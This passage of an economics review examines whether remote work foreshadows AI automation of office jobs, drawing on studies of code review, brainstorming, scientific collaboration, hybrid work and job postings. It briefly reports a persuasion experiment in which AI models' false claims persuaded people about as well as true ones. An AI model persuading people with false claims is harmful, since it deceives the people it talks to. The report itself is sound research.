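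Cognition, which sells a coding agent, finds that models now follow long, careful instructions very well. They do worse when they have to infer what the user left unsaid. They may fix a bug in one place and leave the same bug in nearby code, or write new code when the project already has code that does the job. New engineers make similar mistakes, and reviewers usually correct them with a comment.

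At the leading AI laboratories, software already writes most of the code, but someone still has to decide what to build and check the result. If engineers had spent half their time writing code and software took over all of it instantly, the whole job would go only twice as fast. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's progress, according to Newsroom America. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report was published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and both organizations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen, so the estimate is not a reliable measurement.

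### Feedback from software

Engineers could write code anywhere, and experienced engineers wrote more of it when away from their teams. Training newcomers went better in an office. Software now writes much of the code. So far, this fits the argument that the parts of a job that don't require physical presence will be automated first.

Training fits this pattern less well, because every comment in the American study was delivered on screen, even when the teams sat together. Distance mattered because it made people less willing to ask questions, and perhaps less willing to answer at length. An engineer who hesitates to bother a colleague for a third time may not hesitate to ask a machine, and the machine's answer takes no time from a senior engineer. Presence helped here because of how people behave towards one another, so its benefit does little to protect reviewing from automation.

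It is harder to say whether AI already gives newcomers what senior engineers gave them. There is some encouraging evidence that it can find faults. While Cognition was checking its benchmark, one of its AI agents discovered a security flaw in a project's published code, and a person confirmed it before the company told the maintainer. The closest evidence on teaching comes from the customer-support agents in the previous section, who gained most from an AI assistant when they were new and kept some of the improvement when it was switched off. But support agents often meet similar questions, while a good code review often depends on knowing why a particular firm built something the way it did. Current models are weakest at requirements that nobody has spelled out.

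The retailer's data on comments can't settle the matter because they stop in 2020, before language models could review code usefully. A proper test would, like that study, look at engineers' code after the help had ended. Engineers who merely accept a model's corrections might produce excellent programs but learn very little. The risk is greater if the model also wrote the first draft, because the comments then concern decisions the engineer never made.

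Automated programming also gives firms a reason to have their senior engineers teach more. At the retailer, an experienced engineer who sat with the team gave up roughly half a program a month or more, and that loss matters less once software can write the program. Firms will also still need people who can tell whether a machine's code is fit to use, which FrontierCode suggests they can't take for granted. But an employer that can get the code from software has less reason to hire the newcomer, and a competitor may hire the engineer away after the employer has paid for the training, as often happened at this retailer.

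## Meetings, new ideas and persuasion

Frey and Osborne, and separately Bloom, expect AI to take over much of the office work that people do remotely and to leave people the work they do face to face. Code review was a poor test of this prediction because engineers typed their comments on a screen even when they sat together. Brainstorming, meetings and persuasion are better tests because most people would expect physical presence to matter there.

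### Fewer ideas over video

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav began a laboratory experiment on brainstorming before the pandemic and published the results in Nature in 2022. They recruited 602 people and randomly paired them to work in the same room or over video (Scientific American, *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*). Each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for a Frisbee or bubble wrap, then one minute to pick its best idea. Judges scored the ideas for novelty and value (Axios, *The cost of Zoom*, 2022). Pairs in the same room produced 15% to 20% more ideas (Andrews, *Thinking Inside the Box*, 2022).

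Brucks and Levav then ran a similar experiment with 1,490 engineers who worked for a multinational telecommunications company in Finland, Hungary, India, Israel and Portugal. Random pairs had about an hour to think of new products, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. They had a real incentive, because the company might develop their ideas. Again, pairs who met in person had about 15% more ideas, which were also more original and more varied.

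In the laboratory, pairs on video chose among their ideas at least as well as pairs who met in person, and the engineers' final proposals were equally good in both groups. One possible reason is that a few extra ideas seldom improve the best one by much. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average only 0.07 standard deviations better than the best of 17. A company that needs a single good proposal may therefore lose little by brainstorming over video, while one that wants many different proposals loses more.

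Brucks and Levav think people have fewer ideas over video because they keep their eyes on the screen. They furnished the laboratory rooms with ordinary office objects and some odd ones, such as a bowl of lemons and a skeleton poster. People on video looked more at their partner and less at the room, and they remembered fewer of the objects. Those who remembered more also tended to have more ideas. This is only a correlation, but weaker rapport seems an unlikely alternative explanation, since both groups' language showed the same amount of trust. Brucks suggests turning the camera off while thinking. If that works, remote pairs could have more ideas without sharing a room.

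### Contacts between groups

People get ideas from chance conversations over months as well as from hour-long brainstorming sessions. Yang, Holtz and colleagues studied this at Microsoft in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, using records of emails, messages, calls and meetings, but not their content. The records cover about 61,000 US employees from December 2019 to June 2020, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*. Of these, 18% were already working remotely when the company sent everyone home, according to the University of California, Berkeley's *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021). The researchers used them as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis.

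Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time employees spent with other groups by about a quarter. Employees also took on new collaborators more slowly, dropped fewer old ones, and relied more on email and messages. Yang and colleagues found that having remote colleagues contributed about as much to the change as working remotely oneself. This matches the engineers' experience that one absent teammate could move a whole meeting online.

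Remote work also cut time in meetings and calls by 5%, so the researchers attribute the extra meetings of 2020 to the pandemic itself. This finding casts some doubt on the Indian study of output per hour, which attributed longer meetings to remote work but had no comparison group.

Yang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone at Microsoft had fewer or worse ideas, and they warn that effects on innovation could take years to appear.

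### Distant teams in science

Researchers can look for such slow effects in scientific papers and patents, which go back decades. Lin, Frey and Wu, in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020. They scored each for disruption, based on the later work that cited it. If later authors cite a paper but not the older work it drew on, the paper has probably replaced that work. If they cite both, it has probably extended it. The score is the probability of the first pattern minus the probability of the second, so it runs from −1 to 1, and anything above zero counts as disruptive. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96.

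Among teams working in one city, 28% of papers and 67% of patents were disruptive, compared with 22% and 55% among teams more than 600 km apart. Most of this gap reflects differences in factors such as field, period, team size and the people involved. After Lin and colleagues adjusted for these, the disruptive share fell with distance only from 20.4% to 19.5% for papers and from 58.2% to 56.5% for patents. Distant teams received more citations on average.

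A smaller sample of 89,575 papers gives a clearer picture because their authors had stated who did what. When the same scientist moved from a one-city team to a spread-out one, the chance of helping to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the chance of performing experiments barely changed. Lin and colleagues argue that early ideas are tacit and hard to explain at a distance, whereas later technical work relies on knowledge that is already written down. In distant teams, the most and least cited authors were also much less likely to conceive research together. This resembles the young engineers' loss of feedback, although some one-city pairs were probably students and their supervisors, who would have planned research together anyway.

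Researchers in different cities usually have their own offices, so these results are more about distance between workplaces than about working from home. The cause is also uncertain (Axios, *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas*, 2023).

VoxEU's *Disrupting science* describes an earlier study in which Frey and his co-authors compared teams before and after their members moved apart. Over 60 years, moving apart lowered a team's chance of disruptive work by about 2 percentage points, from 10%, but after 2010 distant teams did better. In University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, Frey suggests that members of distant teams still talk to colleagues at their own institutions and pass on what those colleagues know. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, report a penalty in every period. Because the two studies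 disagree about the years with good video calls, even though Frey worked on both, they are weak evidence that distance still prevents breakthroughs.

Evidence from the pandemic years is inconclusive. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) found that after 2020 research teams became more spread out and papers on subjects other than COVID-19 drew fewer citations in their first year. They attribute the drop in citations to the loss of chance encounters. But much else changed in 2020, and in the longer record distant teams were cited more, so distance alone is unlikely to have caused the drop.

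### Two days a week at home

*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a randomised trial of hybrid work at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. The trial followed 1,612 graduates in engineering, marketing and finance from August 2021 to January 2022. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in all five days.

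Over the six months, 4.8% of the hybrid group quit, compared with 7.2% of the office group. The two groups did not differ detectably in performance reviews or promotions over two years, or in the lines of code that 653 software engineers wrote. Some reviews included a score for innovation, which did not differ either. Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6%, but afterwards they thought it raised productivity by 1%.

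This is the best evidence that graduate jobs can be done partly from home, but the two years of reviews are weaker evidence than they seem. Trip.com extended hybrid work to everyone when the trial ended, so the later reviews compare two groups with the same working arrangement. They show that six months of hybrid work did no lasting harm to those who had it, but they are little evidence about the effects of two years of it. A manager who rates someone's innovation once a year might also miss a 15% change in the number of ideas.

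Staff at the Indian IT company HCL submit ideas through an online portal, and managers and sometimes clients judge them. *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2024) compared the ideas of more than 48,000 employees when they worked in the office, then fully at home, then on a hybrid schedule. At home, employees submitted as many ideas as before, but clients were less likely to rate them highly. Under the hybrid schedule, they submitted 22% fewer ideas, and the drop was largest in teams whose members differed most in how often they came in.

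The HCL study was not randomised, and its estimates are fragile because ideas were rare. An average employee submitted one about every nine years. The researchers' adjusted estimate of the fall, which allows for a steady trend over time, is about two-thirds. That is three times the raw figure, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the adjustments. The contrast with Trip.com is still plausible. Everyone at Trip.com was in the office on the same three days, while HCL's staff largely chose their own. Hybrid work seems to do least harm when people can count on their colleagues being in the office when they are.

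| Who | What the researchers measured | Time span | Result of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pairs | Ideas for using an object, and the choice of one | Six minutes | Fewer ideas, choice no worse |
| Telecommunications engineers | Ideas for products, and the choice of one | About an hour | Fewer ideas, choice no worse |
| Microsoft staff | Emails, messages, calls and meetings | December 2019 to June 2020 | Less contact between groups |
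| Scientists and inventors | Disruptive papers and patents | 1960 to 2020 | Slightly fewer, possibly reversed after 2010 |
| Trip.com graduates | Whole jobs, through reviews, promotions and code | Six months, with reviews for two years | No loss detected, fewer resignations |
| HCL staff | Suggestions for the company and its clients | Monthly, across three work arrangements | Lower quality at home, fewer when hybrid |

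### Better together, or needing people at all

All of these studies test whether people work together better face to face than remotely. For coming up with ideas, they probably do, by a modest amount. None of the studies compares people with software, so they can't show whether a task needs people at all. A 15% advantage for pairs in the same room is a reason for a company to hold its brainstorming sessions in person. It would keep the pair from being replaced only if software did better than two people on video but worse than two people in a room, which is a narrow range.

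The advantage of meeting in person probably also comes mostly from human limitations. People on video calls keep looking at the screen partly because looking away seems rude, which isn't a problem for software. Microsoft's groups drifted apart because people stopped running into each other. A model with access to both groups' files wouldn't depend on chance meetings, but it would miss anything they had never written down. Unwritten knowledge is what mattered on the trading floor, and a model's lack of it is a better reason to doubt automation than the benefit of meeting itself.

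Frey and Osborne argued in 2023 that AI recombines what already exists, and that nobody can say in advance what the software should optimise to produce a breakthrough. "If you want to do something entirely new, what do you prompt it for?" Frey asked in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’* (Meyer, 2023). Their evidence was a crowdsourcing experiment in which AI's solutions had potentially high financial value but were generally less novel than people's. The models in that experiment are now several generations old, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

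Doubts about the originality of software's ideas, right or wrong, concern the software's ability and have nothing to do with physical presence. They would be just as strong if people brainstormed as well over video as in person. If software can supply a long list of passable ideas, people still have to choose among them, which Brucks and Levav found they do well remotely.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

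Persuasion is harder to reconcile with the view that social skill protects jobs. Frey and Osborne predicted that people who can "make their presence felt in a room", motivate and convince would thrive in the age of AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion without physical presence. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text chats without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI model.

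In the first three experiments, people rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more and AI by about 12.9 more. Professional canvassers, who had previously held a median of about 10,000 conversations, moved it by 6.9 more.

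In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

Speed explains much of AI's lead in persuasion. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models sent 294 words almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the models write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, and their advantage over the same debaters, who by then had eight hours of coaching, disappeared. Persuasion depended on the number of checkable claims in a conversation. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. An employer that cares about its reputation or advertising law therefore can't use all of AI's advantage.

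In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on people's opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

These experiments refute the claim that persuading a stranger in writing requires a person, but they don't show what would happen face to face. Speech would probably help the humans, because listeners can't skim, and the models' 294 words take about two minutes to say, while the debaters' 54 take about 20 seconds. The slowed-down models may be a better guide to spoken conversation than the fast ones. They only tied with coached debating champions, but that is probably still better than most salespeople would do. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research finding that video adds only a little to the persuasive power of political messages, which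 suggests that seeing a face matters less than one might think. However, nobody in their experiments had met before, so AI might not outperform someone the listener already knows and trusts.

### When people want a person

The best argument for keeping office workers is that clients and colleagues may want a person present, however good the software's output is. Frey and Osborne expect people to keep handling long-standing relationships. They mention research showing that some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and they think trust built in person helps.

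The persuasion experiments provide little evidence against this reply. Participants had volunteered for a paid chat and couldn't choose their partner, whereas a client who prefers people can refuse to talk to an AI at all. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, but that applies only to people who have already read the message.

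A preference of this kind protects less work than it seems to. Suppose a company's board insists that a partner from its accounting firm attend the meeting where it discusses the accounts. The firm needs that partner for two hours, but the board's demand doesn't require it to keep the eight people who prepared the file, whom the board never meets. Preferences can also change with price, and clients who insist on a person today might accept software at a tenth of the fee. Frey told Meyer that he did not expect the obstacles he and Osborne had described to last indefinitely.

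Colleagues' wish to have one another around protects jobs from automation even less. Many office meetings exist to coordinate the people in them. If software takes over the work of four people on a team of ten, the remaining six may still work better in one room, but they no longer need to meet with the other four.

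## Paper, digital records and the adoption of AI

Some people had to go to the office in 2020 only because their documents were there. When an employer replaces paper with digital records, its staff can work from home, and software can read the same records. Some economists therefore argue that remote work made office tasks easier to automate, as well as showing which ones software might take over.

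### Seals in Japan

People in Japan often stamp a document with a seal, or hanko, where people elsewhere would sign it. According to DW, companies put seals on every official form they produce, and individuals use theirs for mortgages, passport applications and registered letters. China Daily (2020) reported in April that many employees were still commuting because key contracts and proposals were on paper and needed a stamp. Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, told his cabinet that month to look for requirements it could simplify or scrap.

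Japan's Cabinet Office (2020) counted 14,992 administrative procedures in which citizens or businesses had to use a seal. By November, ministries had dropped the requirement or planned to drop it in 14,909 of them (99.4%). In two-fifths of the procedures, no law, ordinance or official form had required the seal.

The ministries had to ask what each seal was for, which might be to prove who had written a document, that the writer meant it, or that its contents were genuine. The Cabinet Office concluded that an everyday seal, which its owner has not registered with the authorities, does little for any of these purposes. An email from a known address, a password or a copy of a driving licence could do the same job, so only registered seals are still required. The 83 procedures that require them include registering a new car, registering a company and documenting how heirs have divided an estate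 for inheritance tax.

Private companies could not easily stop using seals on their own. Government guidance in June 2020 explained that the law did not require seals on many documents that usually carried them, including contracts between private parties. In a survey by the software company Adobe that month, 74% of managers at small and medium-sized companies wanted to abolish seals, but many thought this would be difficult because their clients used them (Library of Congress, 2020).

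An employee who went to the office to stamp a contract needed the paper and the seal, but did not need to be with a colleague or client. Removing the seal requirement also removed an obstacle to automation, since software can submit an online form much more easily than it can stamp paper. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Outline of Immediate Regulatory Reform* set a goal of putting more than 95% of suitable procedures online within five years. But somebody still has to decide whether to agree to the contract, and the reform did not make that decision easier to automate.

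The official figures don't show how much commuting the reform prevented. They count types of procedure, so one that a few dozen people use each year has the same weight as one that millions use. They also record what ministries had decided by late 2020, before most of the changes were made.

### Tickets, threads and shipping containers

Unlike stamped contracts, many office routines were not written down, because people could settle things by talking. In Forked Lightning, Deming argues that remote work forced firms to turn these routines into customer service tickets, shared documents, message threads and entries in customer databases. Suppose a sales assistant used to walk over to the finance team to have an invoice corrected. From home, the assistant files a ticket, which records the request, who dealt with it and what they changed. After two years the firm has thousands of these records.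 It kept them to coordinate its staff, but software can now search or learn from them.

Deming compares this with the shipping container. Dockers used to load crates and loose cargo into ships by hand, which was slow and took many workers. In 1956 the American trucking businessman Malcolm McLean began shipping goods in metal boxes of the same size, which ports could stack, move and track with increasingly automated equipment. In Deming's comparison, remote work put office tasks into containers and AI is the crane. He also uses the argument to explain why firms hire fewer junior staff.

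The comparison is useful but inexact, because a crane can move a container whatever is inside, whereas software that handles the invoice ticket has to interpret the invoice's contents. Language models can also read untidy text, so having a record may matter more than having it in a standard form. For example, the customer-support assistant that helped new agents learned from ordinary chats that nobody had standardized for it.

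Deming gives little direct evidence that remote work produced better records. His main example is JP Morgan's 2020 letter to shareholders, which describes the bank's programme to modernize its technology and become "a digital-first organization". But a bank can replace its computer systems without writing down how experienced staff handle unusual cases.

In the Microsoft study, staff relied more on email and messages when they worked remotely, which fits Deming's account. But in the study of the American retailer, engineers who no longer sat with their teams got fewer of the written comments that can explain why code needs changing. Remote work may therefore have left firms with a more complete record of routine requests but a less detailed record of the reasoning behind skilled work.

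### How to test whether remote work led to AI

Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tested a broader version of the claim with nearly all US online job postings from January 2017 to September 2024. His "technology ladder" theory is that adopting one technology can make the next one cheaper or more attractive to adopt. For each of the 87,032 firms in his main sample, he measured the share of postings that offered hybrid or fully remote work in 2021 and the first nine months of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He then measured the share that mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024.

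Firms that hired more remotely also mentioned AI more often, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Programming and report writing suit both remote work and AI, and a well-managed firm might adopt every useful technology early. Schubert therefore looked for what economists call an instrument, something that pushed some firms towards remote work for reasons unrelated to AI.

His main instrument is competition for staff. Workers value remote days, so a firm is under more pressure to offer them when other local employers can. Schubert did not use what those employers offered during the pandemic, because that might depend on the same things as AI adoption. He used the jobs advertised in 2019 and Dingel and Neiman's classification of which jobs people could do from home:

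pressure to offer remote work = teleworkable share of jobs where the firm hires × teleworkable share of the firm's own jobs

An accounting firm with 90% teleworkable jobs would score 0.54 in a city where 60% of advertised jobs are teleworkable and 0.36 in a city where 40% are, a difference of 0.18. A building company with 10% teleworkable jobs would score 0.06 and 0.04, a difference of 0.02. Schubert adjusts separately for the city's share and the firm's share. His estimate therefore depends on whether being in the first city rather than the second makes more difference to AI use at the accounting firm than at the building company. It doesn't depend on whether office cities or office firms generally use more AI.

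A second instrument replaces the local share of teleworkable jobs with average commuting time before the pandemic, since people with long commutes have more reason to want remote work. To compare occupations within a firm, such as a company's accountants and its warehouse staff, Schubert uses each occupation's teleworkable share instead of the firm's.

### A clear direction and an uncertain size

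With the main instrument, a 10-percentage-point increase in remote hiring raised the share of postings that mentioned generative AI by 0.4 percentage points across firms and by 0.7 points across occupations within the same firm. The commuting instrument gives about 0.5 and 1.1 points, but the within-firm estimate is imprecise because commuting times predict remote work only weakly within firms.

| Estimate | Rise in AI mentions across firms, per 10 points of remote hiring | Rise across occupations within firms |
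|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 0.04 points | 0.005 points |
| Competition for staff | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Competition for staff, without the technology sector | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Commuting time | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |

The comparison within firms best answers the objection about good management, because it removes anything that raises AI adoption equally in all of a firm's occupations, such as a capable chief executive. Schubert also checked whether the remote work predicted by his main instrument was related to changes in hiring before the pandemic. Across firms, it did not predict whether they had been increasing their hiring for AI skills, advanced degrees or remote jobs from 2017 to 2019. It probably would have if the instrument merely identified technically ambitious firms. Within firms, the instrument was too weak in the smaller sample for this check to be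 informative.

The comparison within firms does not rule out another explanation, which is that cities full of office jobs may also have more people who know how to use AI in those jobs. A firm there could find it easier to introduce AI among its accountants than its warehouse staff, even if remote work had no effect. Schubert still finds a clear effect after excluding San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle, the large cities where postings mention generative AI most. This removes the most obvious cases, but other cities could have the same advantage on a smaller scale.

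The estimated effect is implausibly large for a typical firm. The average firm's share of remote postings rose from 1.3% in 2019 to 6.0% in 2021 and 2022. If each 10-point rise adds 0.4 points to the share of postings mentioning AI, this 4.7-point rise should have added about 0.19 points. But the average AI share in the year to September 2024 was only 0.09%, so the estimate implies that the share would have been negative without the rise in remote work. The effect may be large only for firms that offered remote work under pressure, or the estimate may be too high.

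The estimates from the instruments are also more than ten times as large as those from the simple comparison. Schubert infers that firms which freely choose remote work are less inclined to adopt AI. This is surprising because technically minded firms are usually expected to do both, which would make the simple comparison too large. Part of the difference may come from errors in measuring remote work, since some employers allow it without advertising it. Such errors usually shrink a simple correlation.

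In an earlier version, *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2025), the estimates were 0.6 points across firms and 2.2 points within firms. Schubert has since changed which jobs count as remote and how he constructs the instrument for occupations. The effect is positive in both versions, which is some reason to trust its direction, but the within-firm estimate has fallen by two-thirds.

### Better preparation or worse coordination

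Remote work could lead to AI in two quite different ways. A firm may already have bought the data systems and hired the people that AI needs, which makes AI cheaper to introduce. Or it may find that its staff coordinate badly from home, which makes replacing some of their work more attractive. Schubert includes both in a model of a firm's decision. In the model, remote work increases the incentive to adopt AI if:

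saving on the cost of AI + g × ρ × D > g × r

Here g is the amount of a job that AI can automate, ρ is the damage that distance does to coordination, and D is how much the work depends on good decisions. The last term, r, is the extra output that people produce at home, for example because they spend less time commuting. If people produce more at home, a firm gains less by replacing them.

Suppose AI can automate a fifth of a job (g = 0.2), distance lowers output by 5% through worse decisions (ρ × D = 0.05), and saved time raises it by 10% (r = 0.10). The right side of the condition then exceeds the coordination term by 0.01, so remote work encourages AI only if earlier spending on remote work cuts the cost of AI by more than about 1% of output. If worse decisions lowered output by 15% instead, remote work would encourage AI even if that spending didn't cut the cost of AI. Finding that remote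 work increased AI hiring therefore doesn't show that better records were the reason.

There is some evidence that remote work left firms better prepared. Firms that the instrument pushed into remote work hired more people for computing, data management and machine learning, and more managers. Firms that already hired for such technical skills before the pandemic were more likely to mention generative AI in job advertisements when their jobs had a high AI exposure score. This differs slightly from Deming's explanation, because the firm's advantage comes from having technical staff as well as records. It also makes the result across firms less striking, since a firm that hires more data scientists will probably mention AI in more of its advertisements.

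Schubert also examined earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results with investors. The transcripts cover about 15,000 firms from January 2019 to September 2025. He used a language model to find passages about a company's own remote work or its own use of AI, then had the model check its classifications for exaggeration. When executives mentioned investment in remote work, they also mentioned changes to workflows in over a third of calls, data infrastructure in more than a quarter, and cloud and remote access systems in 16%. In 44% of the calls that showed a firm using generative AI, executives said existing data infrastructure had helped, and in 29% they said the same of cloud systems.

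Executives described similar investments in the two sets of calls, but this doesn't show that any particular company reused what it had bought for remote work. Earlier experience with machine learning or analytics was the most commonly mentioned help, cited in 47% of the AI calls, and many firms could have gained it without remote work. Executives also have a reason to tell investors that their past spending prepared them for AI.

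The evidence for worse coordination comes from firms that require office attendance. Among these firms, a 10-point increase in remote hiring raised the share of postings mentioning AI by about 1 point, compared with 0.4 points among other firms. Schubert interprets this as a sign that these employers use AI partly to avoid the problem, since they would be unlikely to risk annoying staff with an attendance rule unless remote work had gone badly. JP Morgan, Deming's example of a bank that became more digital, is also Schubert's example of a dissatisfied employer. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, reportedly told staff that remote work "slows down decision-making".

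This resembles the data-entry calculation, in which slower work at home made software easier to justify. But the comparison between firms is rough. Schubert identified firms that require attendance by matching public information about office policies to a database of companies, and they make up fewer than 1% of the sample. He treated all other firms as having no such rule, even when he didn't know their policy. The firms he identified are probably larger than average, and large firms may respond differently for other reasons. Requiring one office day a week was enough to count, so the group includes many hybrid employers that may be content with remote work. Within firms, the effect was no larger where attendance was compulsory.

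Schubert's two versions also differ on management. In 2025 he reported that remote work led to less AI adoption at firms with stronger managerial skills, consistent with the idea that good managers can make remote work succeed. In 2026 he reports a larger effect at firms with more managerial capacity, and suggests that such firms are better at introducing new technology. Both explanations are plausible, but the results conflict, so the evidence on how remote work leads to AI adoption is weaker than the evidence that it does.

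### Mentions of AI in job postings

A job posting shows what an employer wants from a new recruit, so it misses employees who use a chatbot without being asked and software that a firm introduces without hiring anyone. Schubert accepts this limit and argues that postings reflect official policy better than they reflect private experiments. He also finds that industries which mention generative AI more often in postings report using it more often in earnings calls, with one measure accounting for 45% of the variation in the other. This supports using postings to compare industries, but is weaker evidence about individual firms.

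Only 3.6% of the firms had even one posting that mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024. The data end before AI agents could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person days, so the study covers early adopters of a much weaker technology. Remote work might matter more for adoption now because agents can use the records that firms keep, or it might matter less because almost every large firm is trying AI, whatever its history with remote work.

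An employer that mentions AI in a job posting is offering work to a person. Some of the people hired will use AI to get more done, while others will build AI products for customers. For interpreters and translators, 3% of all postings mentioned generative AI, but 20% of remote postings did. Some of those employers may have wanted translators to correct a machine's drafts, and others may have wanted people to help train the machine. A company that replaced five translators with software and hired nobody would not appear in these figures. The study can therefore support the claim that remote work led firms to seek AI skills sooner, but it can't show that remote work led them to automate jobs.

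### Fewer remote postings after ChatGPT

In the 2025 version, Schubert did look for signs of replacement. He compared the tenth of firms whose jobs were most exposed to generative AI with less exposed firms, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Remote hiring had already been growing faster at the exposed firms, so a simple difference-in-differences would have been misleading. He gave more weight to comparison firms whose remote hiring had followed a similar path in the previous seven quarters.

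After the release, the remote share of postings at the exposed firms fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or about 19% of its earlier level of 18.2%. These firms also posted fewer jobs overall, and remote postings fell more sharply than the total. If firms had only been calling people back to the office, the remote share would have fallen without reducing total hiring. Schubert took the drop in total postings as a sign that AI was replacing some labour.

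UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* went further, claiming that firms that had adopted remote work early appeared to be using AI to replace remote jobs faster than office jobs. The evidence doesn't support a claim that definite. Schubert classified firms by how much of their work AI might do, not by whether they used it, and job postings don't show who lost a job. He also noted that technology companies, which hire many remote workers, made large layoffs in early 2023 that probably had little to do with ChatGPT. Matching firms on their earlier remote hiring doesn't remove that problem if the layoffs hit the firms most exposed to AI hardest.

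The timing also gives reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the gap between the two groups. The gap opened in the last quarter of 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only about a month of that quarter. Few firms could have reorganized their work around a new chatbot that quickly, although some might have delayed hiring while they waited to see what it could do. The August 2026 version of the study omits this analysis and keeps only the effect of remote work on later hiring for AI skills.

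## The fall in entry-level office hiring

Since 2022, employers have given beginners a shrinking share of new jobs. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tracked the share of new hires in junior positions in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. That share was 65% to 69% in 2019 and has since fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points in all four countries. Hiring at the lowest level was 14% to 29% below its pre-pandemic average, while hiring of senior staff was 5% to 21% above it. In the United States, unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to the New York Fed (2026).

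Economists have two main explanations for the fall. AI may now do the routine work that firms used to give to beginners, which would mean automation has already begun in jobs that people can do through a screen. Or remote work may have made beginners more expensive to train. In that case, the fall is evidence that training needs physical presence, and we can learn little from it about automation.

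### Why the two are hard to tell apart

To test either explanation, economists need to know which occupations it should have affected most. For AI, many use an exposure score that Tyna Eloundou and her co-authors published in 2024. They used a language model to classify tasks by whether AI tools could at least halve the time required, then scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that met this threshold. An occupation in which 12 of 20 tasks meet it scores 60%.

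Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, built a more detailed score. They took 19,281 tasks from O*NET and had a language model split each into three to six steps. Preparing a tax return, for example, includes gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income and authorizing the return. Three language models then rated every step on how much time AI could save, whether AI could complete it without a person, and whether people keep an advantage because it needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit judgement. Weighting the steps by the time they take gives three percentages for each task:

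exposure = (time saved + share AI can complete alone + 100 − share where people keep an advantage) ÷ 3

If AI could save 60% of the time on a tax return and complete 45% of it alone, and people kept an advantage in 30% of it, the task would score 58. Laying a roof, with figures of 5%, 0% and 95%, would score 3. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. Dominski and colleagues rated the tasks for four stages of AI, and the average occupation's score rose from 12 before ChatGPT to 45 with AI agents.

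Both methods give physical work a low score. Dominski and colleagues ask directly whether a job needs physical presence. Eloundou's method doesn't include that question, but physical work still scores low because software that produces text and code can't halve the time it takes to lay a roof. Measures of remote work, such as Dingel and Neiman's rule, exclude the same jobs. Lambert and Schindler use the share of an occupation's job advertisements that offered remote days in 2021 and 2022. Their measure is based on what employers did rather than on a rule, but it also gives jobs like roofing a low score.

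Across 683 occupations, this remote-work measure and Eloundou's score have a rank correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation arises because both measures tend to rank office jobs above physical ones. If half of all occupations were physical and half were office work, and every office occupation ranked above every physical one on both measures, the overall correlation would be 0.75 even if the two rankings were unrelated within each half. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that, among office jobs, the ones easiest to do from home are also the ones AI does best.

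Office jobs differ enough in how they rank for remote work and AI exposure to allow some comparison of the two. Lawyers rank higher for remote work than for AI exposure, while the reverse is true of receptionists. The remote-work measure accounts for half of the variation in the AI score, so the other half can help tell the two apart.

*Remote Work and AI*, an unfinished draft by Gallacher (2024), compares both kinds of score with a measure of complementarity, meaning how far AI is likely to help the people in a job rather than replace them. Among 646 detailed occupations, complementarity by itself had no clear relation to whether people could do the job from home. But among occupations with the same AI exposure, the teleworkable ones tended to be less complementary. Complementarity scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, and an occupation's odds of being teleworkable were about a third lower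 if it scored 0.1 higher. Gallacher contrasts customer service, which software might take over entirely, with surgery, where software might help plan the operation.

This somewhat supports the idea that remote jobs are easier to automate and not merely more exposed. But the pattern mostly disappears when Gallacher compares broad occupational groups, industries or cities, and the scores are predictions made before anyone could observe which jobs AI replaced.

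### Both explanations in one regression

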